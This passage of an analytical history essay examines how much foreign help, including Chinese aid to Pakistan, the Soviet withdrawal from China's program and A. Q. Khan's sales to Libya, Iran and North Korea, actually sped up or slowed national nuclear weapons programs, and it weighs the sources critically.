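Most of the detail about the uranium comes from A. Q. Khan, who had reasons to lie. He wrote the letter to his wife on December 10, 2003, weeks before the Pakistani government detained him in January 2004 over his nuclear sales abroad. After he was detained, he wrote an 11-page narrative for Pakistani intelligence. In it he said a Chinese minister had given Pakistan the 50 kg at Khan's personal request, according to NDTV.

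*The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, by Albright and Brannan, describes Khan's long history of shading the truth. In 2010 The Washington Post published a story about Pakistan and Iran based largely on a statement it had verified as Khan's, and he called the story a pack of lies. In *AQ Khan Documents* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Jeffrey Lewis checked Khan's claim that the Soviet Union gave North Korea 200 kg of plutonium in the mid-1950s, which would have been about two-thirds of Soviet production in 1955. Lewis concluded that Khan would say almost anything to avoid blame for his sales.

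Khan also contradicted himself about his career. His article *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment* puts his return to Pakistan in December 1976, a year later than other accounts do. It calls the project an indigenous Pakistani effort and never mentions China.

Khan's claims about Chinese help are still more believable than his claims about his exports. He wanted to be remembered as the man without whom Pakistan would have had no bomb, and a ready-made design and a gift of uranium make that achievement smaller. He did want leverage over his government, and the letter told his wife to give its contents to the press if the authorities turned on him, but such a threat works better if the secrets are real.

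Evidence for the design also comes from sources other than him. American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the weapon design papers that Pakistan had supplied to Libya. In a January 1983 estimate, the CIA had already raised the possibility that China had given Pakistan "a fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information."

The evidence for the 50 kg of uranium is weaker. Dawn's *China-Pakistan ties* quotes a 1983 State Department conclusion that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material, but that help could have been feedstock or advice. American officials told The Washington Post in 2009 that they had known about the transfer for decades and had once confronted the Chinese privately. Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* reports that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists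 knew of no other nuclear power that had given a non-nuclear state such material for military use. The transfer probably happened, but the exact amount and date come largely from Khan.

The official denials are weak evidence, because China and Pakistan would have denied the help whether or not it happened. In December 1982 Chinese diplomats refused to give the United States an unequivocal answer about Pakistan, and in 1989 a Chinese diplomat denied that China had helped with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the 2009 report "baseless," according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009). But an American memorandum from January 1984 referred to "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan" as a fact, even while the United States was negotiating a nuclear trade agreement with China.

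In *Eating Grass*, Feroz Khan attributes his story of the Chinese uranium to A. Q. Khan's accounts, so the book doesn't independently support A. Q. Khan on the most important point. Feroz Khan writes that Pakistan kept the uranium in storage until 1985, when it could enrich its own and offered to return the loan. China replied that the uranium was now a gift, in gratitude for Pakistan's help with China's centrifuges. A. Q. Khan's laboratory then quickly made cores for two weapons.

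Mansoor Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022) tells the history from the PAEC's side of its bureaucratic feud with A. Q. Khan. Noor's *Book Review* (2023) notes that the book draws on an interview with Munir Ahmed Khan, the head of the PAEC and A. Q. Khan's great rival. Mansoor Ahmed argues that the PAEC had settled on centrifuges before A. Q. Khan offered his help, and that Pakistan built its whole fuel cycle largely on its own. He accepts that the stolen Urenco information was useful, but thinks A. Q. Khan exaggerated his own role.

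If Ahmed is right, foreign help of every kind saved less time than most accounts imply. His main source had as much reason to play down Khan's laboratory as Khan had to play it up. But PAEC had a separate weapon group from 1974, whichever of the two men was more honest, and that matters a great deal for judging how much the Chinese design helped.

### What the design saved

The dates support Dennis's view that China's blueprint hardly affected the pace of Pakistan's program. Pakistan's designers had already been working for seven or eight years when the blueprint arrived. If they needed nine years, 50% longer than the six France took, they would have had their own design in about 1983.

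Khan said his laboratory carried out successful cold tests in 1983 and early 1984. A cold test sets off a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. Koch and Topping date cold tests to 1986, but they may mean a later series. On Khan's dates, the tests came within about two years of the blueprint's arrival. The blueprint may have sped up the designers' work, or they may have been nearly finished when it arrived.

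The Chinese design could have sped up the first weapon only if Pakistan's own designers would otherwise have finished after the country had enough uranium for a core. Producing the uranium probably took longer than designing the weapon would have, so the Chinese design seems to have saved at most a year.

The Chinese design probably helped Pakistan more by assuring it that the weapon would work than by saving time. Khan said that the leadership decided against testing in the mid-1980s because the Americans were supplying Pakistan with weapons and money for the war in Afghanistan. A government that can't test has good reason to want a design that someone else has tested, but it still has to build its own copy correctly, which Pakistan was slow to do. Burr writes that Pakistan had no weapon that a fighter jet could really deliver until 1995, more than a dozen years after it got the blueprint.

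### What the uranium saved

If Pakistan really left the 50 kg in storage until it could make its own, the uranium did not speed up the program before 1985 but served as insurance. If India or Israel had destroyed Kahuta, or the centrifuges had crashed again, Pakistan could still have made two bombs. This use fits Zia's reported reasons for requesting the uranium. Storing it also fits the idea of a loan, since a borrower who expects to return uranium has reason not to machine it into bomb parts.

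But insurance against losing a plant also helps if the plant is slow, and Kahuta was slow. Khan claimed to have reached 90 percent enrichment by early 1983, but that could have been only a few grams. The State Department judged in its June 1983 paper that Pakistan still had far to go. Koch and Topping say that Kahuta began operating in 1984. They estimate that Pakistan had made between 157 and 263 kg of highly enriched uranium by 1991, when it reportedly agreed to stop enriching above 5 percent.

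Spread evenly over seven years, that comes to 22 to 38 kg a year. A Pakistani weapon needed 20 to 25 kg, so at that rate Kahuta would have produced enough for its first weapon during 1985. Output almost certainly started below the average, which makes 1986 or 1987 more likely. The Chinese uranium therefore gave Pakistan enough material for a weapon years before its own plant did, even if Pakistan chose to keep it in storage.

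Khan said he wrote to Zia on December 10, 1984, to report that Pakistan could explode a weapon at a week's notice. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the Chinese uranium was still in storage, because the core would then have had to come from Kahuta, which had barely started. The core may instead have been Chinese, in which case the storage story is wrong or incomplete. Or Khan, who tended to exaggerate, may have been trying to impress Zia.

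The feedstock gets much less attention than the 50 kg, but it may have saved more time. The five tons of 3 percent gas contained about 100 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly four weapons after losses. Enriching natural uranium to 3 percent takes more than half the work of making weapons-grade uranium. A plant that took a year to make a bomb's worth from the Chinese gas would have needed about two and a half years with natural uranium, so the gas would have saved about 18 months.

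We don't know whether Khan's laboratory used the gas this way. Khan gave no delivery date, and he may have kept the enriched gas for tests. The natural feedstock would have mattered if Pakistan couldn't yet make enough of its own. Khan wrote that the Chinese also helped the PAEC set up its plant for producing the gas, which suggests supply was a problem at some point.

### When was the first weapon ready?

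The estimate of time saved depends on whether "first weapon" means a device that could explode in an emergency, a complete bomb, or a bomb that the government had decided to assemble.

| Date | What Pakistan had | Basis | Time saved by Chinese help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | A device ready at a week's notice | Khan | One to four years if the core was Chinese; about 18 months at most if it was Pakistani |
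| 1985 | Cores for two weapons, made from Chinese uranium | Feroz Khan, relying on A. Q. Khan | About two years |
| 1987 | Barely one weapon | Burr; Jo and Gartzke also use this year | None to 18 months |
| 1990 | Assembled weapons | Kroenig; an American finding that Pakistan had assembled several cores | Little or none |

The four-year figure depends on the 1984 date being correct and on Pakistan having needed everything China sent. Without the weapons-grade uranium from China, Pakistan would have had to wait until 1986 or 1987 for Kahuta to produce its own. Without the enriched feedstock, Kahuta might have taken at least a year longer.

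If the 1987 date is right, the 50 kg of Chinese uranium saved Pakistan almost no time, because Pakistan could make its own by then. But that date is hard to reconcile with the account of the uranium being kept in storage. If Khan's laboratory made two cores in 1985, Pakistan should have had material for more than one weapon by 1987. Either the cores were made later than Khan said, or the rest of the weapon wasn't ready.

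In 1990 the United States concluded that Pakistan had decided to assemble nuclear cores. Pakistan's engineers had probably been able to do this for some time, so the timing depended on a political decision, and faster technical work in the early 1980s would have made little difference.

Of these dates, 1985 is the most reasonable for a first usable weapon. By then Pakistan had a tested design, several years of its own design work and, according to Khan, material for two cores. Without Chinese help, it would probably have reached the same point in about 1987, which is why the estimate is two years. If Khan made up the uranium transfer, the best estimate falls to a year or less.

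An American forecast made before the reported transfer gives a rough check on how much time Chinese help saved. In January 1979, US intelligence expected Pakistan to test a uranium weapon by 1983, and thought 1984 "more likely," according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. Khan claimed to be ready in 1984. If both dates are right, Chinese help saved no time. But US forecasts of Pakistan's progress tended to be too early. In July 1982, US intelligence thought Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986, while Burr puts the real figure for 1987 at barely one. If the 1979 forecast was too early by a similar margin, Pakistan needed the help to come close to it.

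## What happened when the patron stopped helping?

The estimates for Israel and Pakistan rest on guesses about how each country would have managed alone. Cases where a patron pulled out halfway require less guessing, because the same engineers then had to finish the same plants without its help. The Soviet Union pulled out of China's program in 1960, and China tested a bomb in 1964. France canceled Pakistan's reprocessing plant in 1978, and Pakistan got its bomb by enriching uranium instead. In both countries, the projects still waiting for their main equipment stalled worst.

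### What the Soviet Union promised China

China began its weapons program in 1955, expecting Soviet help. According to Zhang's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017), officials planned to start with plutonium because an enrichment plant would cost so much and use so much electricity. They asked for an enrichment plant anyway during talks in Moscow in 1956. The request surprised the Soviet negotiators, who two days later offered diffusion equipment that their own country had just retired. China built the enrichment plant near Lanzhou and the plutonium complex at Jiuquan, both in the northwestern province of Gansu.

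Help with the bomb itself came in 1957. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was repaying Mao for his support after rivals tried to remove Khrushchev that June. In an agreement signed on October 15, the Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride to start the enrichment plant.

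According to Russian sources, 640 Soviet specialists worked on China's nuclear program, while a former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000. In the summer of 1958, Soviet weapon designers spent about six weeks teaching Chinese specialists how to assemble and detonate a bomb, according to Ichikawa's *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (2019). Moscow limited the lecturers to a 1951 design, and each could discuss only his own part of it.

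The Soviet Union also refused to train Chinese apprentices at its own diffusion plant, so China built a training laboratory in Beijing, where Soviet experts taught the future operators. This comes from China's official nuclear history, which the American government translated in JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988).

### From refusal to recall

Khrushchev soon regretted the deal. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island controlled by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. It then stalled when the Soviets asked to examine an American missile that had landed unexploded in China. Soviet officials began stalling too. They asked China to build a secure storeroom for the bomb model and then complained that the storeroom wasn't secure enough, while the model sat under guard in sealed railcars.

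On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership approved a letter withholding the model for the time being, saying that news of it could wreck test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. The leaders added that the delay wouldn't hurt China, which needed at least two more years to make any fissile material.

Chinese officials expected the rest of the help to stop soon, so they rushed to install Lanzhou's equipment while Soviet experts were still there. In December 1959 the experts said that cleaning the main building would take more than a month. The managers assigned over 1,400 people, who finished in a day, and the first machines were installed on December 27. This story comes from the official history, which may have exaggerated it.

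Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant the refusal only as a warning. If so, it worked against him, because it gave China 14 months to learn from the remaining specialists. The last of them left by August 23, 1960. They took important blueprints home and burned other papers, although some gave documents to their Chinese colleagues. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* describes Chinese teams piecing shredded Soviet papers back together. Of the 30 nuclear projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete.

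### Two production lines

The withdrawal caught China's two routes to fissile material at very different stages.

| | Lanzhou (enriched uranium) | Jiuquan (plutonium) |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins on site | Spring 1958 | March 1960 |
| State in August 1960 | Main building finished, most equipment on site | Reactor foundation and concrete base only |
| Still missing | Some important components; uranium hexafluoride | Reactor core parts, main pumps, heat exchangers; a choice of reprocessing method |
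| Stoppage | None | 22 months |
| First weapons material | January 1964 | September 1968 |
| First test using it | October 1964 | December 1968 |

Even at Lanzhou, which had the machines, producing enriched uranium took much more work. Inspectors found 1,395 problems with the construction and installation. Workers replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed more than 10,000 leaks, while factories across China made the parts that the Soviets had never delivered. The staff finished installing the equipment in November 1962 and needed another 14 months to produce weapons-grade uranium. Following the Soviet start-up plan would have taken about six months longer.

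The plant also had no uranium hexafluoride to enrich. The Soviet Union had promised to supply the gas for the early period of operation, but in June 1960 it refused even to share the technology for making it. A research institute outside Beijing then built a pilot line around two simple stoves, each two meters high, and made 18.5 tons of the gas by October 1963. Lanzhou didn't start its first group of machines until April 1963, so the lack of Soviet hexafluoride probably wasn't what delayed it.

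Jiuquan had far less to build on. Most of what had arrived was bulky outer equipment for the reactor. Chinese designers had 60 to 70 percent of the construction drawings, but they couldn't finish the rest without technical data on the missing parts. Factories had to design hundreds of special items themselves, some from only a block diagram. The reactor started up on October 20, 1966.

Soviet help with reprocessing was worth even less, because the designers hadn't settled on a method when the Soviets left. In 1964 China dropped the Soviet process and adopted PUREX, the method the United States used. China's pilot plant began separating plutonium in September 1968.

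Plutonium therefore arrived more than four and a half years after weapons-grade uranium. Missing deliveries explain only part of the gap. Lanzhou had a head start of nearly two years, and China chose to extend it by putting scarce people and materials into the plant that was closer to completion. The Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao launched in 1966, later disrupted the pilot reprocessing plant.

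Counting from the start of work on each site removes the head start. Lanzhou took a little under six years to produce weapons material and Jiuquan took eight and a half. The difference of nearly three years roughly measures how much time the delivered equipment saved. Lanzhou's priority and the Cultural Revolution push that estimate up, but it is also pushed down because a diffusion plant is probably harder to build from nothing than a reactor and a small reprocessing plant.

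### What the withdrawal cost China

The withdrawal probably delayed China's first bomb by two years at most. In June 1959, the Soviet leadership thought China was at least two years from producing fissile material, which meant mid-1961 at the earliest. China's own planners had aimed in 1957 for a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962. The Lanzhou plant delivered fissile material in January 1964, two to two and a half years after those dates. The withdrawal probably didn't cause all of that delay, because big projects usually run late anyway and China was in an economic crisis so severe that some of Lanzhou's workers were thinking of going home to farm.

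Khrushchev's decision to withhold the bomb model may not have delayed China. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Chinese weapon designers began studying the science of the bomb in early 1960. By the end of 1962 they had a systematic understanding of how an implosion weapon worked, a year before Lanzhou had any uranium for them. A workshop at Jiuquan made the first core in May 1964, and China tested the bomb on October 16. The 1958 lectures had given the designers a start, so they did not do this entirely alone.

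The value of the earlier Soviet help is more disputed. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed it shortened China's program by at least 15 years, a figure that *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects because the help was so guarded. China's official history stresses self-reliance, but Ichikawa objects that it leaves out some of what China received, such as a magnetic enrichment machine with 250 tons of electromagnets that the Soviets dismantled in Moscow and shipped over. John Lewis and Xue Litai argue in their history of the program that Soviet help was critical early on but that the Chinese did most of the work, according to the summary in Publishers Weekly's *China Builds the Bomb*.

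Both governments had reasons to exaggerate their own share. Yet the official history describes the Lanzhou plant, which produced all the weapons-grade uranium in the 1964 bomb, as "basically completed" when the Soviets left. That admission is especially useful because it goes against the book's main theme. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and they are almost certainly right. The fifteen-year figure is much harder to believe, since China built the Jiuquan reactor in under seven years with little Soviet equipment.

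### The French plant that Pakistan never got

Pakistan lost its French patron at an earlier stage. It had signed a contract in October 1974 for a reprocessing plant at Chashma, but the United States feared that Pakistan would use the plant for weapons and pressed France to withdraw. By early 1977 the French were willing to cancel, according to NonPro Archive's description of a British file, *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023). British officials doubted that Pakistan would agree to cancel before its election that March. Work on the site continued until France pulled out in 1978.

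Neither France nor the United States wanted the cancellation to look like a surrender to American pressure. A senior American official warned that this impression would "severely embarrass" the French president, according to Dawn's *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive*. Washington still wanted France to announce the cancellation publicly, but the French refused, according to the State Department's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978). General Zia blamed the Americans anyway. He said relations with the United States were at their "lowest ebb," according to the Wilson Center, and Pakistan secretly began looking for technology to finish the plant itself.

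Work at Chashma didn't get far. The National Security Archive quotes one description of it as an "empty shell" that stayed that way for decades. How much technology France had already handed over is unknown, but Chashma didn't have a nearly complete set of machines to get working, as Lanzhou did.

Pakistan was already well on the way to enrichment by the time of the cancellation. By A. Q. Khan's account, his centrifuges had enriched their first uranium before France pulled out. According to the description in NonPro Archive's *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023), British officials were preparing in 1978 to stop exports to Pakistan of inverters, which supply centrifuge motors with power at the right frequency. The cancellation made the centrifuges much more important by removing the main alternative.

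Enrichment also made the program harder for foreign governments to stop. France could stop Chashma with one decision, but Khan's laboratory bought its equipment piece by piece from many companies, so other governments had to find and block each order. The National Security Archive reports that American officials hoped export controls would delay the program and make it more expensive, even if they couldn't stop it.

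The Chinese-assisted reactor at Khushab was still unfinished in 1997, so the plutonium route took at least another 19 years. France's withdrawal caused only some of that delay, because plutonium became less urgent once the centrifuges worked.

The cancellation of the French plant at Chashma probably delayed Pakistan's first bomb little, if at all. If Pakistan had a usable uranium weapon in about 1985, that was seven years after the cancellation. The plant would have needed used fuel, and Pakistan's only power reactor, at Karachi, was under international inspection. Pakistan would have had to divert fuel from the inspected reactor or build another one, and Israel's reactor at Dimona took about five years to build even with French builders. Even if the Chashma plant had been completed, it might not have produced a bomb any sooner than the centrifuges did.

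### What a patron can take back

When Moscow recalled its advisers, work at Lanzhou slowed but didn't stop, because China already had enough of the machines and of the knowledge needed to run them. By the spring of 1960, 595 key staff at the plant had a basic grasp of diffusion technology, and the Beijing laboratory could go on training others and testing solutions to the plant's problems. Without the machines, that knowledge would have been of little use for years.

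A patron has leverage only until the recipient finds a substitute for what it still needs from the patron, such as spare parts, fuel or people. China replaced Soviet uranium hexafluoride within about three years and the missing reactor equipment within about six. At Dimona, de Gaulle's order to stop helping had little effect because the French companies' engineers stayed.

This makes it hard for a patron to choose when to use its leverage. A threat to withdraw is strongest before the main equipment arrives, when the recipient has the most to lose, but the patron often still wants the friendship then that the deal was meant to secure. Khrushchev waited until the relationship had soured, and by then Lanzhou's machines were arriving. Shen and Xia report that Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to send the bomb model a blunder. The refusal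 came too late to stop China and used up Moscow's remaining leverage.

A second supplier can further weaken the patron's hold. Canada had cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan by early 1977, but that year China was offering help with the Karachi reactor, which Canada had built.

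## Why did foreign help fail or slow some programs?

Foreign help failed most completely in Libya, which bought an enrichment program from A. Q. Khan but lacked the engineers, factories and managers to get it working. Some scholars argue that imported technology can even slow a program down. The evidence for that is weaker, and the best of it concerns centrifuge plans that Khan stole, rather than plans a foreign state gave him.

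### After the technology arrives

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery divides the spread of a weapons technology into four stages, and acquiring the technology is only the first.

| Stage | What happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | A new user gets access to the technology | Export controls, monitoring, regulation, cyber security, sabotage |
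| Adoption | The user puts it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, an unsuitable organization, low absorption capacity |
| Integration | The user changes its existing systems to fit | A complicated program, poor governance, weak motivation, no manufacturing at home |
| Stabilization | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | Arms control, stronger norms, confidence-building, ways to show that a technology is for civilian use |

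Most of his argument is about how recipients adopt and integrate foreign technology. A centrifuge or a blueprint usually arrives without the tacit knowledge of the people who designed it. A design whose creators could easily order aluminum parts and precision engineering may also be useless in a country where nobody supplies either. A recipient's ability to put imported technology to work, called its absorption capacity, therefore depends on its industry, its staff, and whether its managers can concentrate on one problem and let people experiment. A program that lacks these may commit to a machine it can't build.

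Integrating foreign help gets harder as a program grows. A program designed around gaseous diffusion, for example, can't easily switch to centrifuges. Montgomery thinks weak government motivation also held back several programs, including Japan's and Brazil's. Both countries are on Kroenig's list of recipients, so at least two of the twelve may have failed to build a bomb mainly because they didn't want one enough.

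Montgomery adds that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it. That would explain why so much of the help disappointed, but it also weakens the claim that help slows programs. A country with few engineers would have been slow anyway, so its slow progress after getting help doesn't show that the help held it back.

### The centrifuge that Khan stole

Centrifuges are hard to keep running. According to the National Security Archive, the Manhattan Project gave up on them because they couldn't operate for long without breaking down. The simplest successful type, called subcritical, has a short rotor that stays below the speed at which vibrations could destroy it. Supercritical machines are longer and faster and enrich more uranium, but they are much harder to build.

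Khan's stolen plans were for a supercritical centrifuge with several connected rotors. By Montgomery's account, Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler subcritical centrifuge, and switching to Khan's design forced it to revise its enrichment plans, which caused delays. Pakistani industry couldn't make the parts, so Khan had to buy them abroad.

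Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, according to estimates by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Montgomery cites. Countries that developed subcritical centrifuges on their own took two years on average. On those figures, Pakistan lost four years by starting from a stolen design.

The estimate comes from Kemp (2014), *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, which argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered the history of 21 centrifuge programs and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that 14 countries had built centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Peter Jenkins cites the same article in *Rethinking the Prevention of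 Nuclear Proliferation* but gives a slightly different count, saying that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. On either count, most countries that wanted centrifuges got them without foreign help or theft.

But Khan's early progress makes the six-year figure hard to interpret. He began centrifuge work in Pakistan in 1976 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment chronology, had working prototypes by April 1978, when he first enriched uranium. That is about two years, the same as Kemp's average for the simpler machines. Six years from 1976 is 1982, so the longer figure presumably measures the time to a design ready for large-scale production. If the two-year average measures only the time to a first working machine, most of the gap between the two figures disappears.

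The countries also differed in more than their choice of machine. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges independently, but both had much stronger industries than Pakistan did in the 1970s. Kemp replies that the work takes so few people and such ordinary tools that many or most of today's developing countries could do it. Even if that is true today, it may not have been true of Pakistan in 1976. A subcritical machine also enriches less, so a bomb program needs more of them, and building the bigger plant would have used up some of the time saved on design.

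The stolen design may well have delayed Pakistan, but four years looks like an upper limit. The case is also a poor test of what a patron can do, because Urenco's engineers did not come to Kahuta to explain their drawings, whereas French engineers spent years at Dimona.

### Libya's unopened crates

Khan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. As the details came out, experts disagreed about how much his customers had gained. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) warned that developing countries trading with each other would get nuclear weapons sooner and more cheaply, and would eventually make export controls irrelevant. *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) found that none of the three had significantly cut its development time, which was clearly true of Libya.

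Libya first bought centrifuges and parts in 1997, enough for at least 220 machines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. From 2000 it wanted a more advanced model. According to Carnegie, the whole order was for a plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a factory to make more, and a weapon design. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) recounts that after Muammar Gaddafi gave up the program in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original packing crates. An American government report concluded in 2005 that Libya had been unable to "put them together and make them work."

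Some of the crates may have been new, since parts were still on their way to Libya in 2003. But Libya had owned centrifuges for six years by then and had made very little progress with them. Khan blamed his customers, saying the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." He had a reason to play down what his sales had achieved, but in Libya's case the independent evidence supports him.

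Much of that evidence comes from Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programs for her book *Unclear Physics*. In Good Authority's *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (2018), she writes that Libya's nuclear scientists earned low salaries, weren't exempt from military service and sometimes missed work for long periods without the regime seeming to notice. There were few graduates because Gaddafi saw higher education in science as a source of opposition, and the oil industry competed for the best ones. The Libyans felt that Khan had cheated them by selling them old equipment, but Braut-Hegghammer thinks the lack of skilled people at home was the bigger problem.

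Gaddafi wasn't fully committed either. Throughout the 1990s he pursued the bomb while offering to trade the program for better relations with the United States. He could bargain with the program even if it never produced a bomb, so he may have had little reason to press his engineers for results.

None of this suggests that Khan's equipment slowed Libya down. Kemp names Libya as a country held back by its own political and bureaucratic institutions, and Libya had no promising design of its own for the imports to displace. It wasted its money, but it probably wouldn't have got closer to a bomb if it had bought nothing.

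### Iraq and the damage done by managers

Jacques Hymans argues that the way a government treats its scientists matters more than what it buys, and that a state unable to run its own research is hardly any better at using another country's. Nuclear research depends on large numbers of highly educated people who cooperate and take the initiative. Managers get this by respecting scientists' professional judgment, while rulers who rely on fear and greed get laziness, corruption and blame-shifting.

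*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* points out that all seven countries that launched weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten that started later did. It argues that if technical difficulty decided the outcome, the early projects should have failed more often. Most of the later projects were in developing countries with weak state institutions. Poverty alone doesn't explain the difference, since China built its bomb during a period of famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Dictatorship doesn't explain it either, because even Stalin left Soviet physicists a good deal of autonomy.

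Iraq is Hymans's main example. In 1981 Saddam Hussein released his top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him back in charge. The work went well for a few years, but in the mid-1980s Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over. He had teams duplicate each other's work in competition, and he ordered drastic technical changes whenever progress seemed slow. In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test.

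By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium. It did have some highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that it had legally bought from abroad in the late 1970s. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam ordered a crash program to turn the fuel into a bomb, but that stalled too. Iraq had imported the material that usually takes longest to get, but Hymans says its scientists were too exhausted and divided to use it.

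Braut-Hegghammer's research gives a much more favorable picture of Iraq's program. She writes that Saddam stopped party members from driving out scientists who weren't members, and gave the program privileges and almost unlimited resources. In her view, the program was close to a breakthrough in 1990, and Iraq would most probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid- to late 1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* summarizes her finding that Iraq almost succeeded, while Libya did not come close.

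The two accounts can both be true. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer explains that neither leader knew how his scientists were doing, and that scientists mostly ran the programs without interference from the leader. But Kamel wasn't the leader, and Saddam may not have known how much damage Kamel was doing. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* adds that Saddam had fragmented the Iraqi state to protect his own power, which made oversight difficult.

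Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb. Hymans concedes that a well-motivated team with Iraq's equipment could probably have built one within a couple of years. Braut-Hegghammer's account is better grounded because she studied archives and interviewed scientists from both countries, although former weapons scientists might want to be remembered as having nearly succeeded. Hymans is probably right that bad management delayed Iraq by years, but his claim that the program had already collapsed from within is less convincing.

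Iraq is a weak example of foreign help slowing a program, because for most of the 1980s Saddam told his scientists to do without it. He worried that buying abroad would alert other governments, and ordered the scientists to choose technologies they could master. They picked old, inefficient methods and slowly made progress. When Kamel looked for help abroad against Saddam's orders, Braut-Hegghammer says, the scientists' experience left them well placed to use it. They had only a short time to use it before the 1991 Gulf War.

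Military attack is a simpler explanation for some of these failures. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that Israel stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran because it was willing to attack them and accept the consequences, while South Korea refused to risk a war with the North. This explanation fits Syria better than Iraq. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both date Iraq's dedicated weapons program to the months after Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981, so the bombing, which was meant to prevent a weapons program, seems to have prompted Iraq to start one.

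### What North Korea and Iran made of their imports

North Korea is the best evidence against the skeptics' view. It reportedly got its centrifuges from Pakistan in exchange for missiles. Braun and Chyba cite unnamed officials who said that North Korea began giving Pakistan plans for its Nodong missile as early as 1993. Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge blueprints and components in 1998. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, said in 2005 that Khan had sent "probably a dozen" centrifuges, according to AFP's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005). A dozen was far too few to enrich uranium for a bomb, but American officials thought it was enough for North Korea to copy the design.

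North Korea copied centrifuges well, but still took roughly a decade to get from samples to home production. It chose the P-2, a better Pakistani design than the P-1 that Khan had first built from the stolen plans, and was making the parts itself by about 2009, as Montgomery acknowledges. This didn't speed up its first bomb, because its 2006 test used plutonium. The centrifuges instead gave it a second source of fissile material, at a time when a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium production.

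North Korea could do this because it already knew how to build nuclear plants. Its engineers had apparently used published technical literature to base their reactors on a British design from the 1950s. By 1989 they were extracting plutonium. Good Authority suggests that North Korea learned to rely on itself after China cut back its support in the 1960s. If so, losing a patron early may have made the country better at using foreign technology later.

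North Korea is a difficult case for Hymans's argument, since few governments are more coercive. He noted in 2012 that its first nuclear test had essentially fizzled and that the second hadn't worked properly either. But by 2018 the country had what Braut-Hegghammer called advanced nuclear weapons capabilities. She credits Kim Jong Un with sparing scientists from his purges and tolerating their failures, which is close to the management that Hymans recommends. A brutal government seems able to succeed if it treats its scientists less harshly.

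Iran started more slowly. Khan's network offered it 2,000 P-1 centrifuges in 1987, but it bought only a few. The Iranians recognized that the design was poor, but by Montgomery's account they didn't manage to test a machine with a new design until 2009. Knowledge of Khan's design also helped the creators of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A state that buys a widely sold machine runs the risk that its opponents have studied it too.

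Hymans used this record to suggest that Iran might fail even without outside pressure. He wrote that Iran had taken 25 years just to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent. Yet by 2014 Iran had 19,000 centrifuges, according to Jenkins. The poor imported design may have delayed Iran, but it did not prevent the country from building a large enrichment industry.

The length of the delay depends on what Iran would have done without Khan's help. If an Iranian team had started on a simple centrifuge in 1987 and matched Kemp's two-year average, it would have had a working design in 1989. That is hard to believe of a country that was still at war with Iraq in 1987 and had so much trouble with Khan's machine, though the trouble came partly from the machine itself. Iran's slow start is equally consistent with Khan's help having slowed it and with Iran having needed most of those years to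 train its engineers.

### Did Pakistan's government approve the sales?

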